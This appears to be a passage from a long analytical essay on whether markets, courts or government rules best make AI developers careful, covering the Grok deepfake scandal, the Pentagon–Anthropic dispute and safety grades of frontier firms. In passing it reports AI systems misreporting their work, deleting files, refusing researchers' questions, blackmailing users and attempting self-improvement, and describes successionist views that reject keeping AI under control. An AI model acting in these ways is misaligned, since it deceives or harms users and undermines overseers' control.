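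Apple and Google kept the Grok app in their stores although campaigners and American lawmakers asked them to remove it. A federal purchasing agreement offered Grok to every agency for 42 cents, but The Next Web reports that few took it up. Some of the opposition concerned inaccuracy and bias, which might matter more to buyers than the images. Only 0.174% of surveyed American consumers and workers paid for Grok, against more than 6% for ChatGPT. xAI had lost half of its 12 co-founders by February, though Reuters does not attribute their departures to the scandal.

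By contrast, xAI clearly took notice of governments. A news report in the records of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) describes how X limited Grok's image tool to paying users on 8 January and a week later stopped Grok's account on X from making pictures of real people in revealing clothes. The limits did not cover Grok's own app and website. Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) reports that xAI also said it blocked such images where they were illegal, which suggests that the company was following the law more closely than the wishes of the people pictured. Authorities in Britain, Canada, Brazil, California and elsewhere had opened investigations, and X had reason to take them seriously because Brazil had blocked the whole network in 2024 until it obeyed a judge's order.

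Even so, the curbs were incomplete. Reuters found in February that Grok still made sexualised pictures of people after users told it that those people did not consent. Explicit deepfakes of famous women were still on the platform in June, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). SpaceX kept the image generator's "Spicy" mode while telling investors that it raised the risk of lawsuits, lost advertisers and exclusion from some markets. The company set aside more than $500 million for possible litigation losses, only part of it for Grok, according to Zeff and Dave (2026), in *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. That is about 0.2% of xAI's valuation in February. Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX and X, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued Over Alleged Grok Profits* (2026), but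 not until November, more than ten months after the images appeared.

### Hidden risks and people who never bought anything

Economists explain why Grok's customers did so little by pointing to an externality. The user who asked for an undressed picture of a woman got what he wanted, while the harm fell on her, and she was not the one paying xAI. A boycott by everyone Grok harmed would barely have reduced its sales, because many of those people had never been customers.

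A defender of markets can reply that courts exist to correct this by making the company pay the people it hurts. That may eventually work for the Grok images, since the victims can show the picture and name the company. Askell and colleagues give examples where lawsuits would not work. If AI-made text and images gradually destroy people's trust in what they read online, no single company caused the damage and nobody can sue for their share of it. Future generations also can't sue or take their business elsewhere.

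The other standard objection is that buyers can't inspect a model. The usual reply is that they don't need to, just as diners seldom inspect kitchens. Most bad restaurants still lose business because people talk and critics write reviews. Independent testers play a similar role for AI, as do newspapers that report each embarrassing failure within hours. This reply works well for frequent failures, but buyers who wait to see what goes wrong learn nothing useful from a catastrophe that happens once.

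Developers may be ignorant too. An overconfident company will spend too little on safety, even if its customers would pay for more, because it sees no problem to fix. This ignorance is not total, since OpenAI's tests found Astra's faults before any customer could. The summer's intrusions are less reassuring, because OpenAI discovered some of them only afterwards.

The argument for markets also depends on progress being gradual enough for customers to respond. Askell and colleagues consider a developer that expects a single system to suddenly put it years ahead of everyone else. Such a company would care much less about repeat business, since it might hope to dominate its rivals before its customers had time to complain. Researchers use models of AI races to study the separate question of whether a close contest also makes careful companies hurry.

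### A company cannot lose more than it owns

A developer would still spend too little on preventing the largest disasters even if buyers knew every risk, courts were quick, and it had to pay for all the harm it caused.

Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion, about what SpaceX was worth in February by the terms of the xAI deal. It plans to release a model that has a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected cost to society is

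0.001 × $10 trillion = $10 billion.

A precaution that costs $3 billion would remove the risk entirely, so society would gain $7 billion by it. But the company can lose only what it has. If the disaster happens, its owners lose $1 trillion and the victims go without the other $9 trillion. The company's own expected loss is therefore

0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion.

Shareholders reject spending $3 billion to avoid an expected loss of $1 billion because it is a bad deal for them. The company has done nothing illegal or irrational, but lawsuits do not fully deter it because it could not pay for the harm it might cause. Economists call such a company *judgment-proof*.

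The problem gets worse as the company gets smaller. A start-up worth $10 billion that released the same model would expect to lose $10 million, and would turn down any precaution that cost more than that. A company would need to be worth over $3 trillion before the precaution paid for itself. The developers with the least to lose have the weakest reason to be careful, and this is a bigger problem if they are also the ones trying hardest to catch up.

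There are two decent replies. The precaution might also improve the product, as human feedback did. If it brought in $2.5 billion of extra profit, the company would spend $3 billion to gain $3.5 billion in total, and would go ahead for mostly selfish reasons. Managers might also be more cautious than the calculation implies, because a bankruptcy ends their careers, while a shareholder with a hundred other investments barely notices. Both replies help in some cases, but neither makes the company count the missing $9 trillion. Some proposals for compulsory insurance aim to do that.

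This problem doesn't arise for smaller harms. If the same company risks causing $50 billion in damage, it can pay for all of it, so its expected loss equals society's. For harms up to that size, the argument for markets backed by courts is strong, provided victims can prove who harmed them.

### Harms that private incentives reach

Private incentives work best on harms that are frequent, visible and traceable to one firm. A coding agent that deletes files will annoy thousands of people in a week, and they will all know who made it. Its developer already has strong reason to fix the problem, and a regulator would probably add little except paperwork. Astra's repeated misreporting of its work is another harm of this kind.

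The Grok case shows that these three conditions are not quite enough. Grok produced the images extremely often, anyone on X could see them, and nobody doubted which company's model had made them. Traceability helped the prosecutors, but it did not make customers leave, because the images were not harming them. Buyers can discipline a developer only if the harm falls on them, or at least on people whose opinion they share.

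The incentives work badly on harms that are rare, vast or delayed. Suppose a model helps somebody design a pathogen. Customers would have no run of smaller incidents to learn from, and months might pass before anyone fell ill. Investigators might never establish which model the attacker used, particularly if it was an open-weight model altered on his own computer. If they did trace it, the developer could not pay for the damage. The case for binding rules rests mostly on harms of this sort, so developers' good behaviour over ordinary defects is weak evidence that they would prevent them.

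### How much pressure the public applies

Companies might still take care over rare disasters if the public demanded it strongly enough. Reuters and Ipsos polled 1,277 American adults online from 17 to 20 September 2026, with a margin of error of 3 percentage points. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. Slowing AI development was a good idea to 55% and a bad one to 13%. Safe and responsible development was the higher priority for 73%, and staying ahead of other countries was for 23%. Only 11% thought AI was having a positive effect on society, while 39% thought the effect was negative. A CBS News poll from the same month, reported in *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

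These are large majorities, and a company that wants to sell to the public can hardly ignore them. But the poll measured opinions, not purchases, and many worried people presumably still use ChatGPT at work. Most respondents also wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards, so they were largely asking for law. Public worry puts pressure on a careless developer mainly through the threat of legislation, and a developer that expects Congress to do nothing can wait for the worry to pass.

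## The case that government action would make things worse

Opponents of US federal safety standards for AI doubt that officials would care about safety more than the companies do, or even be better at ensuring it, as supporters of the standards assume. Opponents can accept that some developers are careless and that customers and lawsuits will not stop all of them, yet still think that a government influenced by elections, lobbyists and generals would put the public in more danger. Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, grants that competition may push AI forward too fast, but argues that this justifies government involvement only if governments can reliably improve the companies' incentives. He sees little reason to think they can.

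### Short-sighted governments

Tabarrok argues that a politician who prevented a global catastrophe would get little credit, because most of the harm would have fallen outside any one country's borders and probably after the next election. He points to public debt and climate change, where governments have left large burdens to future generations. Politicians listen more to organised groups with something to lose now. At a Senate hearing on AI in 2023, one senator asked about royalties for local news and another about royalties for the country singer Garth Brooks. A third read out Altman's warning that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and suggested that he might have meant the effect on jobs.

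Military power is different, because governments benefit from it quickly. Tabarrok gives the example of nuclear technology, where governments strictly regulated civilian power while racing each other to build bombs. Weapons advanced as a result, while civilian power, the useful application, stagnated. He doesn't estimate how much of the stagnation regulation caused, and nuclear power also had to compete with cheap gas. He expects rules on AI to slow companies in the same way without restricting armies.

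In a discussion of Tabarrok's essay on the forum LessWrong, one commenter asked why anyone who distrusts governments for looking no further than the next election would trust companies, which look no further than the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok replied that a retiring farmer could exhaust the soil in his last season, but he looks after it because otherwise his farm would sell for less. A politician about to leave office has no such asset to sell. This is a good answer for harms that a buyer would inherit. But a share price cannot fall below zero, so it does not reflect whatever part of a disaster the company could not pay for.

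Another commenter asked how leaving companies alone would stop governments from building military AI. It wouldn't, so the nuclear example mainly shows that rules for companies would leave a large danger in place. To show that rules would increase the danger, Tabarrok would also need to argue, for example, that governments would care less about safety than the companies they slowed down, or be worse at it.

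Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI, agreed in the same discussion that regulation often goes wrong, but compared it to surgery on a patient who will probably die without the operation. Richard Ngo distrusted this reasoning because the surgery may kill a patient who turns out to be fairly healthy. He thought some of the stronger proposals had a real chance of producing a totalitarian state, or of putting AI in the hands of governments that would control it worse than companies would. Much of their disagreement is about how dangerous unregulated AI is.

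### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the American government punished a developer for insisting on limits that the developer considered matters of safety and civil rights. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) reports that the administration's AI plan of July 2025, "Winning the Race", had already called for removing "unnecessary barriers". In a January 2026 strategy memo, Pete Hegseth, secretary of the Department of War, as the Pentagon now also calls itself, told the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend. He wanted the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him listing "test and evaluation" among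 the barriers the department was "blowing up". Judging by these statements, the Pentagon was less motivated by safety than some of its suppliers were.

Hegseth's memo also required new AI contracts to permit "any lawful use". Anthropic, whose models the Pentagon already used on classified networks, asked for exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) says that current models are too unreliable for such weapons and that such surveillance violates Americans' rights. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth declared the company a "supply-chain risk" and said that no military contractor could do any business with it.

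Two courts have since reached opposite results, because the Pentagon had relied on two different statutes. In August Judge Rita Lin struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public statements, although she accepted that the military should have wide latitude in choosing suppliers (CDR Salamander, 2026, *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*). In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The second statute, unlike the first, does not require the supplier to have a hostile motive (Steptoe, 2026, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and in late November Morse expected it to do so (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

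The Pentagon reasonably worried that a model might refuse to cooperate during an operation. It told the appeals court that people could die if that happened, and it had evidence that Claude had refused some researchers' questions at one agency. Many people would also object to a private company deciding what an elected government's army may lawfully do, and Anthropic itself says operational decisions belong to the military. But the Pentagon could have addressed this worry by buying another model, without telling its contractors to cut all ties with Anthropic.

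Seventeen former national security officials argued in a brief that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if it may be blacklisted for any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). Anthropic's rivals gained from the dispute. By May the Pentagon had agreed to use models from xAI, Google and six other companies on its classified systems (Congressional Research Service, *Federal Government and Anthropic*, 2026). This was only a few months after the undressing scandal involving xAI's chatbot, Grok. The financial damage to Anthropic may be small, however. Its Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, while its revenue in May was running at over $47 billion a year, and Claude became Apple's most popular free app in the United States the day after the ban.

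Other parts of the government behaved differently. Reuters' *Federal agencies skirt Trump’s Anthropic ban to test its advanced AI model* (2026) relays a Politico report that the Commerce Department's AI standards centre was testing Mythos for hacking skills despite the ban. Klare describes the White House becoming more cautious too. In June Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for testing frontier models before release, and a presidential memorandum required rigorous testing of AI for national security and banned its use for unlawful surveillance. The memorandum also let agencies drop suppliers that repeatedly acted inconsistently with the administration's policy.

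The dispute is a strong argument against giving officials broad discretion over developers, but a weaker one against a law with fixed duties. Hegseth was using purchasing powers, and a clear statute might have protected Anthropic from him. Discretion over releases would give officials more power over developers than the ability to cancel contracts. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models, and Anthropic had to switch them off for everyone until the department relented 18 days later. Masnick (2026) noticed that investors who had accused President Biden of wanting to shut down powerful models cheered the move. A safety law can also exempt the military. Constantin (2026) points out in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* that the European Union's AI Act excludes defence.

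### Rules that miss their target

Rules might also do harm when the officials behind them mean well. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* makes this case through short stories, including one about Alice, who works on safety at an AI company and suspects that a new model has dangerous abilities nobody has found. A federal agency will not approve the model because it has become slightly worse at recognising people with facial tattoos, so her manager tells her to fix that or lose her job. Congress wrote the rules before anyone had invented the technique that worries her, and everyone involved knows they are out of date.

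In another story, researchers who want computing power for a harmless experiment on how models work keep getting refused, while large laboratories and arms companies get approval. The agency knows those companies, and its forms suit the kind of request they make. The author presents the stories as illustrations, and some of them are incompatible with each other. The supporting evidence is real but limited. The National Environmental Policy Act, a 1970 American law, requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. Tabarrok notes that oil and gas projects have exemptions that wind and solar farms lack, so a law that environmentalists fought for now slows the replacement of fossil fuels.

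In Alice's story, paperwork displaces useful work only because her company has a fixed number of safety staff. The effect of a rule also depends heavily on whether it reaches careless developers. In the earlier invented example, nine careful developers each have a 1% risk of causing a disaster and a careless one has a 50% risk. If a clumsy rule doubles the careful developers' risk and does nothing about the careless one, the chance of at least one disaster rises from 54% to 58%. If the same rule also halves the careless developer's risk, the chance falls to 37%. That rule would do net harm only if it raised each careful developer's risk from 1% to more than 5%. So a rule can waste a lot of Alice's time and still be worth having if it changes what the careless developer does.

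Kokotajlo tries to avoid Alice's problem by proposing to require information from developers instead of fixed tests. Developers would have to tell the public what their internal systems can do and publish their reasons for believing that those systems have the intended goals. Alice could then have written about the danger she suspected, if her manager allowed it.

### Who writes the rules

In September 2026, Amodei called for independent evaluators and a slower pace, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX agreed on the need to slow down. Many smaller companies saw this as an attempt at *regulatory capture*, the shaping of rules to suit established firms. David Bellamy works at the Institute of Foundation Models, an Emirati-backed developer of open models that he estimates is about six months behind the leaders. He told NPR (*How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*,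 2026) that in an industry-wide freeze, whoever has the strongest model today would dominate the market. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian start-up Cohere, said a privately coordinated slowdown was "not a neutral safety policy".

Huang and Isaac reported harsher reactions in *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown*. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, called the plan "a cartel by any other name". The venture capitalist Bill Gurley objected to evaluators with ties to Anthropic and said of any future regulators that "it can't be anyone they know, and they can't write the rules". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had already asked, "What better way to create demand than to create a problem?", suggesting that laboratories talked up security dangers because they planned to sell security products.

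Investors had been making a broader version of the complaint for years. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policies the greatest threat to start-ups. In October 2026 their firm organised events at San Francisco's Tech Week, where founders and investors were delighted with the White House's refusal to regulate. According to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026), they expected the refusal to raise profits at companies building AI for defence and security. They were also happy to have the government as a customer, and one speaker began with the $1 trillion defence budget, of which $13.5 billion would go to AI and autonomous systems.

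The economic argument is that many compliance costs are the same for large and small companies. Townhall's *Congress Wants to Hand Big AI a Government-Protected Monopoly* (2026) argues that the leading companies already have the lawyers, data centres and political access to survive audits and federal approvals, while newcomers would be overwhelmed by paperwork. A hypothetical $20 million audit would cost about 0.04% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its May rate, but 40% of the revenue of a start-up that takes in $50 million a year. Legislators can exempt small companies, but that would also exempt small developers who are careless about safety. They can instead apply the rule to any model with dangerous abilities, whoever built it, which would cover those developers but put the cost back on the start-up.

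Gomez, Gurley and Jensen Huang mainly question Anthropic's motives, but a rule that serves Anthropic's interest can still be a good rule. The critics have interests too. Huang's company, Nvidia, sells chips to nearly everyone in the industry, and a slowdown would presumably hurt its sales. Companies can also capture a government to prevent rules. Johnston (2026) reports in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* that the firm helped launch a $100 million political fund and successfully pushed for an executive order against state AI laws, and that former partners took important government jobs.

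Concern about regulatory capture was part of why Kokotajlo left OpenAI. He feared that complicated testing rules would spare the big companies that most needed to stop, and he thinks a simple pause would be harder to corrupt. But Bellamy's complaint applies to a pause, which preserves the leaders' advantage even if they had no part in designing it.

### The price of delay

If advanced AI would cure diseases, delaying it would cause deaths. Matthew Barnett estimated how many in the discussion of Tabarrok's essay. About 0.7% of the world's population died each year before the pandemic, so if advanced AI would prevent nearly all of those deaths, a one-year pause would lead to about 57 million deaths. For someone who cares mainly about people alive today, the pause is worth it only if it lowers the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.7 percentage points.

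Kokotajlo thought that a pause just before AI matched people's general abilities would lower the risk by ten percentage points or more. Barnett put the total risk at not much above 10%, so he could hardly accept a reduction that large. He still found it plausible that a pause would lower the risk by the required 0.7 points, though he was sceptical of people's explanations of how it would help.

That bar is high because the calculation assumes that AI would end death almost immediately. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths at first, the bar falls to 0.07 points, and if the rule also delays AI by two months instead of a year, it falls to about 0.01. Giving weight to future generations would lower it further, while counting lost income and non-fatal illness would raise it. The argument from delay is therefore strong against long pauses but weak against short tests, unless the tests cause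 long delays.

Drug regulation shows how government action can make things worse. Officials who approve a harmful drug will see its victims in the newspapers, but nobody can name the patients who died waiting for a good one. Tabarrok expects this bias, which makes harm from inaction seem less serious than harm from action, to produce costly rules on AI. But caution sometimes prevents harm. In 1960 Frances Kelsey of the American Food and Drug Administration held up approval of thalidomide, a sedative that caused birth defects in more than 10,000 babies, very few of them American.

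### Losing the lead to China

NPR reports that Trump said of fears about rogue AI that "the only one that is happy about it is China". Senator John Cornyn, a Republican, told developers that they were free to slow down but that their competitors, including the nation's adversaries, would not. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* describes a scenario in which America bans most AI research after a frightening film. Researchers move to India and Australia, China continues its work, and within four years the world is in the same position as before the ban, except that the leading countries care less about safety.

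This argument counts against a particular rule only if the rule would slow American companies enough to matter, China would keep going, and a Chinese lead in AI would be more dangerous than a faster American race. A ban could easily erase America's lead of a few months, while a requirement to report break-ins would barely affect it. Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, rejects the assumption that China would keep going and wants Washington to negotiate a joint freeze with Beijing. It is also hard to know whether any rule could bind Chinese developers.

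The argument also counts against slowing down voluntarily, since China would catch up just as fast. Opponents of regulation who tell Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down on their own can't consistently treat losing the lead as a decisive objection. Hostility to a careful company can also weaken America. The former officials who supported Anthropic in court warned that the government could lose access to advanced AI by excluding the company, and the Congressional Research Service cites reports that the June shutdown renewed other countries' efforts to rely less on American technology.

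### What they would do instead

Few of these critics want AI companies to be exempt from the law. David Sacks would rely on product liability instead of official approvals, according to Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission can use its existing powers, and says it has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over dangers to consumers. An advantage of general law is that AI companies did not write it, but lawsuits cannot make a company pay in full for a disaster that does more damage than the company is worth.

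Security work is more promising. Trump's June order called for a clearinghouse where government and industry would work together to find and repair software flaws. Once a flaw is repaired, no attacker can use it, even with a model from a developer who ignores every rule. The government can also set standards as a customer. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the June memorandum makes reliability and control a condition of national security contracts. That gives suppliers a reason to meet the standard, though a developer who doesn't want the contract can ignore it.

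Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says AI safety will not be solved "behind the closed doors of a handful of frontier labs". Public money for outside research would fit that view, and could pay for safety work that companies neglect. These measures also depend less on the government caring about safety, which it might not. A badly run clearinghouse wastes money, while a badly run licensing agency could close a careful company. But measures like research funding and a clearinghouse work best when defenders can fix weaknesses in advance, and would do much less about an engineered pathogen.

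## How much developers differ in their aims and safety work

Supporters of binding rules say that some AI developers are careful and others careless, and opponents rarely dispute this. If every company able to build a dangerous model already took safety seriously, rules would mostly burden companies that did not need them. The unilateralist's curse would remain, though, because it can arise even among careful developers if their judgements differ. The case for rules therefore depends partly on what developers want and how much work they put into safety.

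### Seventy-two projects

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American research group, made the first systematic attempt to compare developers' aims and safety work. In *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Baum (2017) looked for every project trying to build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can reason across a wide range of subjects. He found 45, most of them at universities or companies. The academic projects tended to say they wanted to advance knowledge, and the corporate ones to benefit humanity. The companies were also more likely to work on safety, contrary to the view that the profit motive leads developers to neglect it.

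*2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) repeated the earlier survey with a wider search. The search covered journals, conference proceedings, websites, and databases of start-ups and software, and found 72 projects in 37 countries that had shown signs of activity in the previous three years.

The researchers then read what each project had published and sorted its aims into categories. Thirty-eight projects said they wanted to help humanity as a whole, and 26 wanted knowledge or the intellectual achievement of building AGI. Five were transhumanist, meaning they hoped to benefit advanced biological or mechanical beings, possibly including the AGI itself. Three mentioned ecosystems and three mentioned animals. Some projects had several aims, and 18 had stated none that the researchers could classify.

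Only three projects said they wanted to make money, although 45 belonged to for-profit companies. Fitzgerald and colleagues counted only explicit statements, and few companies announce that they are in it for the profit. Their figures on safety have the same weakness:

| What the project had published about AGI safety | Projects |
|---|---|
| Evidence of dedicated safety work | 18 |
| Acknowledgement of the problem, but no dedicated work | 12 |
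| Arguments that the concerns are mistaken | 4 |
| Too little to classify | 38 |

Only a quarter of the projects were demonstrably working on safety. The 38 that said nothing about safety might have been working on it privately, but Fitzgerald and colleagues think the data strongly suggest widespread neglect. The count of four dismissive projects is probably too low, because a project that did some safety work but called other people's fears misguided was counted in the first row.

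A bigger problem is that the survey gives a hobbyist's project the same weight as Google's. Fifty-three of the projects had about 15 full-time staff or fewer, and some were one person's side project. The only four large ones were DeepMind and OpenAI, which were collaborating on safety research, and two brain-simulation projects in Lausanne. With some well-funded exceptions, the projects that neglected safety had little prospect of building anything dangerous.

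Hardly any of the 72 projects are now at the frontier. Of the nine leading companies that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, graded in July 2026, only OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta (then Facebook) had a project on the 2020 list. Anthropic, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek did not exist yet, and Fitzgerald and colleagues had looked for AGI projects at Alibaba and Amazon but found none. Training a leading model now costs far more than a university department can spend, so most of the academics who wanted AGI for its own sake no longer compete at the frontier. The survey is therefore good evidence that people with very different aims want to build AGI, but it reveals little about the few developers who can now attempt it.

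### What developers say they want

Some people building advanced AI think it may kill everyone. An insider quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He believes that Anthropic is trying its best, but that there is not yet a plan for aligning AI far more capable than people. Logan Graham leads the Anthropic team that attacks the company's own models to find out what they can do. He wants standards for the whole industry because models can now hack systems, blackmail users and attempt to improve themselves, according to Revell's *Anthropic calls for industry-wide AI safety standards* (2026). People with these beliefs usually justify building AI by arguing that somebody less careful would otherwise build it first.

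Developers who admit to being mainly commercial are harder to find. Musk and Altman helped found OpenAI in 2015 to "benefit humanity", and Mint recounts that the company later deleted the word "safely" from its mission statement. *Hearing The Fire Alarm*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Altman told reporters in Congress he was open to compulsory testing before release, but that the "right version matters a lot". He also thought independent federal audits made sense. These remarks are weak evidence of his motives, because a businessman who expected rules anyway and wanted tolerable ones might say the same.

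Accelerationists are easier to identify. The investor Marc Andreessen has argued that slowing AI down will cause deaths. His firm owns stakes in several developers but runs none of them. Among the companies that build leading models, France's Mistral seems closest to this outlook. The experts who graded Mistral for Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) concluded that the company's leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI and sometimes dismiss them. Mistral sells AI for defence and disclaims responsibility for how its customers deploy it.

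A smaller group would accept AI as humanity's successor. *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) quotes Vox's definition of successionists as people who think AI is "our rightful heir" and that it is wrong to hold the machines down or even to align them with human values. They would hand over the world to AI even if people then went extinct. Such a person might have no safety motivation in the usual sense, because they would want the outcome that others consider a disaster.

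The best-known scientist with views of this kind is Richard Sutton, who shared a Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning. In IBM's *AIに学習を教えた男によれば、人間レベルの知能は思っているよりも近い*, he compares AI systems to children, and expects that people will guide and teach them and that they will eventually become independent. He warns that people who treat AI as an adversary may end up with systems that resist them. This view is much milder than Vox's definition, and someone could accept all of it while hoping that humans flourish. But it rejects the aim of keeping AI under control, which most safety work assumes.

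Elon Musk has often described an argument in which Larry Page, Google's co-founder, called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about digital minds. Page has not set out his position at length in public, so the story comes mainly from Musk, who now competes with Google.

### How many of them run a frontier company

None of the nine companies appears to have a leader who openly wants AI to replace humanity. Page stopped running Google's parent company in 2019, though he remained one of its most powerful shareholders. However, Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that Sutton left John Carmack's company Keen in July to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses. The leading models train in data centres that use far more power. If Sutton succeeded, limits on computing power would not constrain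 him.

One remark by Musk sounds successionist, but it isn't enough to show that he is a successionist. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, recalls him saying that carbon-based life may be just the "bootloader" (the small program that starts a larger one) for silicon-based life. Musk might have meant this as a fear, and he helped found OpenAI partly because he didn't want Google to control AI.

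Torres thinks this way of counting misses most of the danger. According to Torres, many people in Silicon Valley want "posthumans" to take over from our species but reject successionism, because they want to become the posthumans themselves by merging with machines or uploading their minds to computers. If these people count, the group is much larger and probably includes some who work at frontier companies. But their plan requires an AI that does what they want, so they have a strong reason to work on controlling it, even if their aims are alarming.

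Resignation might be more common at the laboratories than enthusiasm or indifference. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a conversation with a man who builds AI at a large company. He expected a superintelligent AI to rule humanity permanently. He called this "not my preferred outcome", but he saw no way to stop it and feared extinction more. He is one unnamed person, though Teslo found after three weeks in San Francisco that his way of thinking was not unusual there. A developer who believes the outcome is already settled has little reason to give up speed or money to change it, however much he dislikes it.

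So frontier developers are less ideologically varied than those on the 2020 list. Their leaders mostly say that they want to benefit humanity and that AI could be dangerous, but they differ more in what they do about it.

### The July 2026 grades

The Future of Life Institute publishes the most detailed comparison of companies' safety work. Its staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators, such as whether a company lets outsiders test a model before release and whether it protects whistleblowers. They used public documents and a questionnaire, which five of the nine companies returned. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, from A (4 points) to F (0 points), and the institute averaged the results. The December scores below are from the previous edition, the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

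| Company | Score, December 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Overall grade, July 2026 | Grade for current harms, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- | C- |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | D- |
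| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 | F | F |

The top three companies' scores barely changed between the two editions, while four of the five companies below them scored lower. The average gap between the two groups grew from about 1.3 points to 1.5. Changes in method may explain some of this, because the institute added two indicators on harm and one expert.

The overall scores partly measure how much a company publishes. The institute admits that it often cannot distinguish poor safety work from poor disclosure, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. Its grade for current harms depends more on results, including models' performance on safety tests and publicly known incidents. Z.ai and Alibaba, which have not published safety frameworks, get better grades for current harms than Meta, which has. The experts marked Meta down partly for its record on child safety. Anthropic's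 lead over the two Chinese companies also shrinks, from about 1.8 points overall to one full grade for current harms.

The institute is not neutral either. It organised an October 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, and it gives companies credit for endorsing that call and for answering its questionnaire. These are only two of the 37 indicators, so they can hardly explain the wide gap between Anthropic and xAI. The choice of experts probably matters more, since several are prominent advocates of regulation.

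The companies differ least on the gravest risks. For their plans to control AI at least as capable as people, Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the rest an F. One expert called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". One could reasonably say that Anthropic is safer than xAI, but the experts do not think any of the companies is ready for what it is trying to build.

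The grades also show that being based somewhere with strict regulation does not make a company careful. Mistral came last although it is based in the European Union, which has some of the world's most demanding AI laws. The experts attributed the Chinese companies' ratings largely to Chinese regulation rather than to the companies' own initiative. Yet Z.ai and Alibaba scored almost twice as high as DeepSeek under the same national rules, so the companies' own choices must also affect their scores.

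### Counting the safety staff

A Bloomberg columnist writing in Mint tried to measure the effort that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI put into safety by counting the staff who worked on it. The companies would not give her the numbers, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to estimate them from LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Glass.ai found 373 people working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy, or about 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic employed 119 of the 373.

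OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic objected that the estimates were too low, though none offered a better figure. Anthropic said safety was part of all its key teams' work and that the count "materially understates" how many people mainly work on reducing risk. xAI did not reply. Glass.ai counted generously in some ways, by including people on temporary safety fellowships and outsiders who report flaws for a reward, but could easily have missed employees who say little about their jobs online. Even if it missed two out of every three safety employees, the true share would be only about 10%.

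Headcount is also a crude measure of safety work. The column notes that about a dozen people did most of DeepMind's Nobel-winning work on protein folding, and one person was the main author of the moral guidelines Anthropic trains its models to follow. Small teams can achieve a lot if the company listens to them. The estimate is better evidence of priorities than of results, because it suggests that even the companies most worried about AI employ many more people to make it powerful than to make it safe.

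### Stated concern and conduct

AI company leaders' statements about risk are a poor guide to what their companies do. Future of Life Institute's *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* reports that the chief executive of Z.ai signed the call for a ban on superintelligence, yet his company got an F for its plans to control such a system. The experts behind the July index also found that reassuring statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their commercial behaviour or lobbying.

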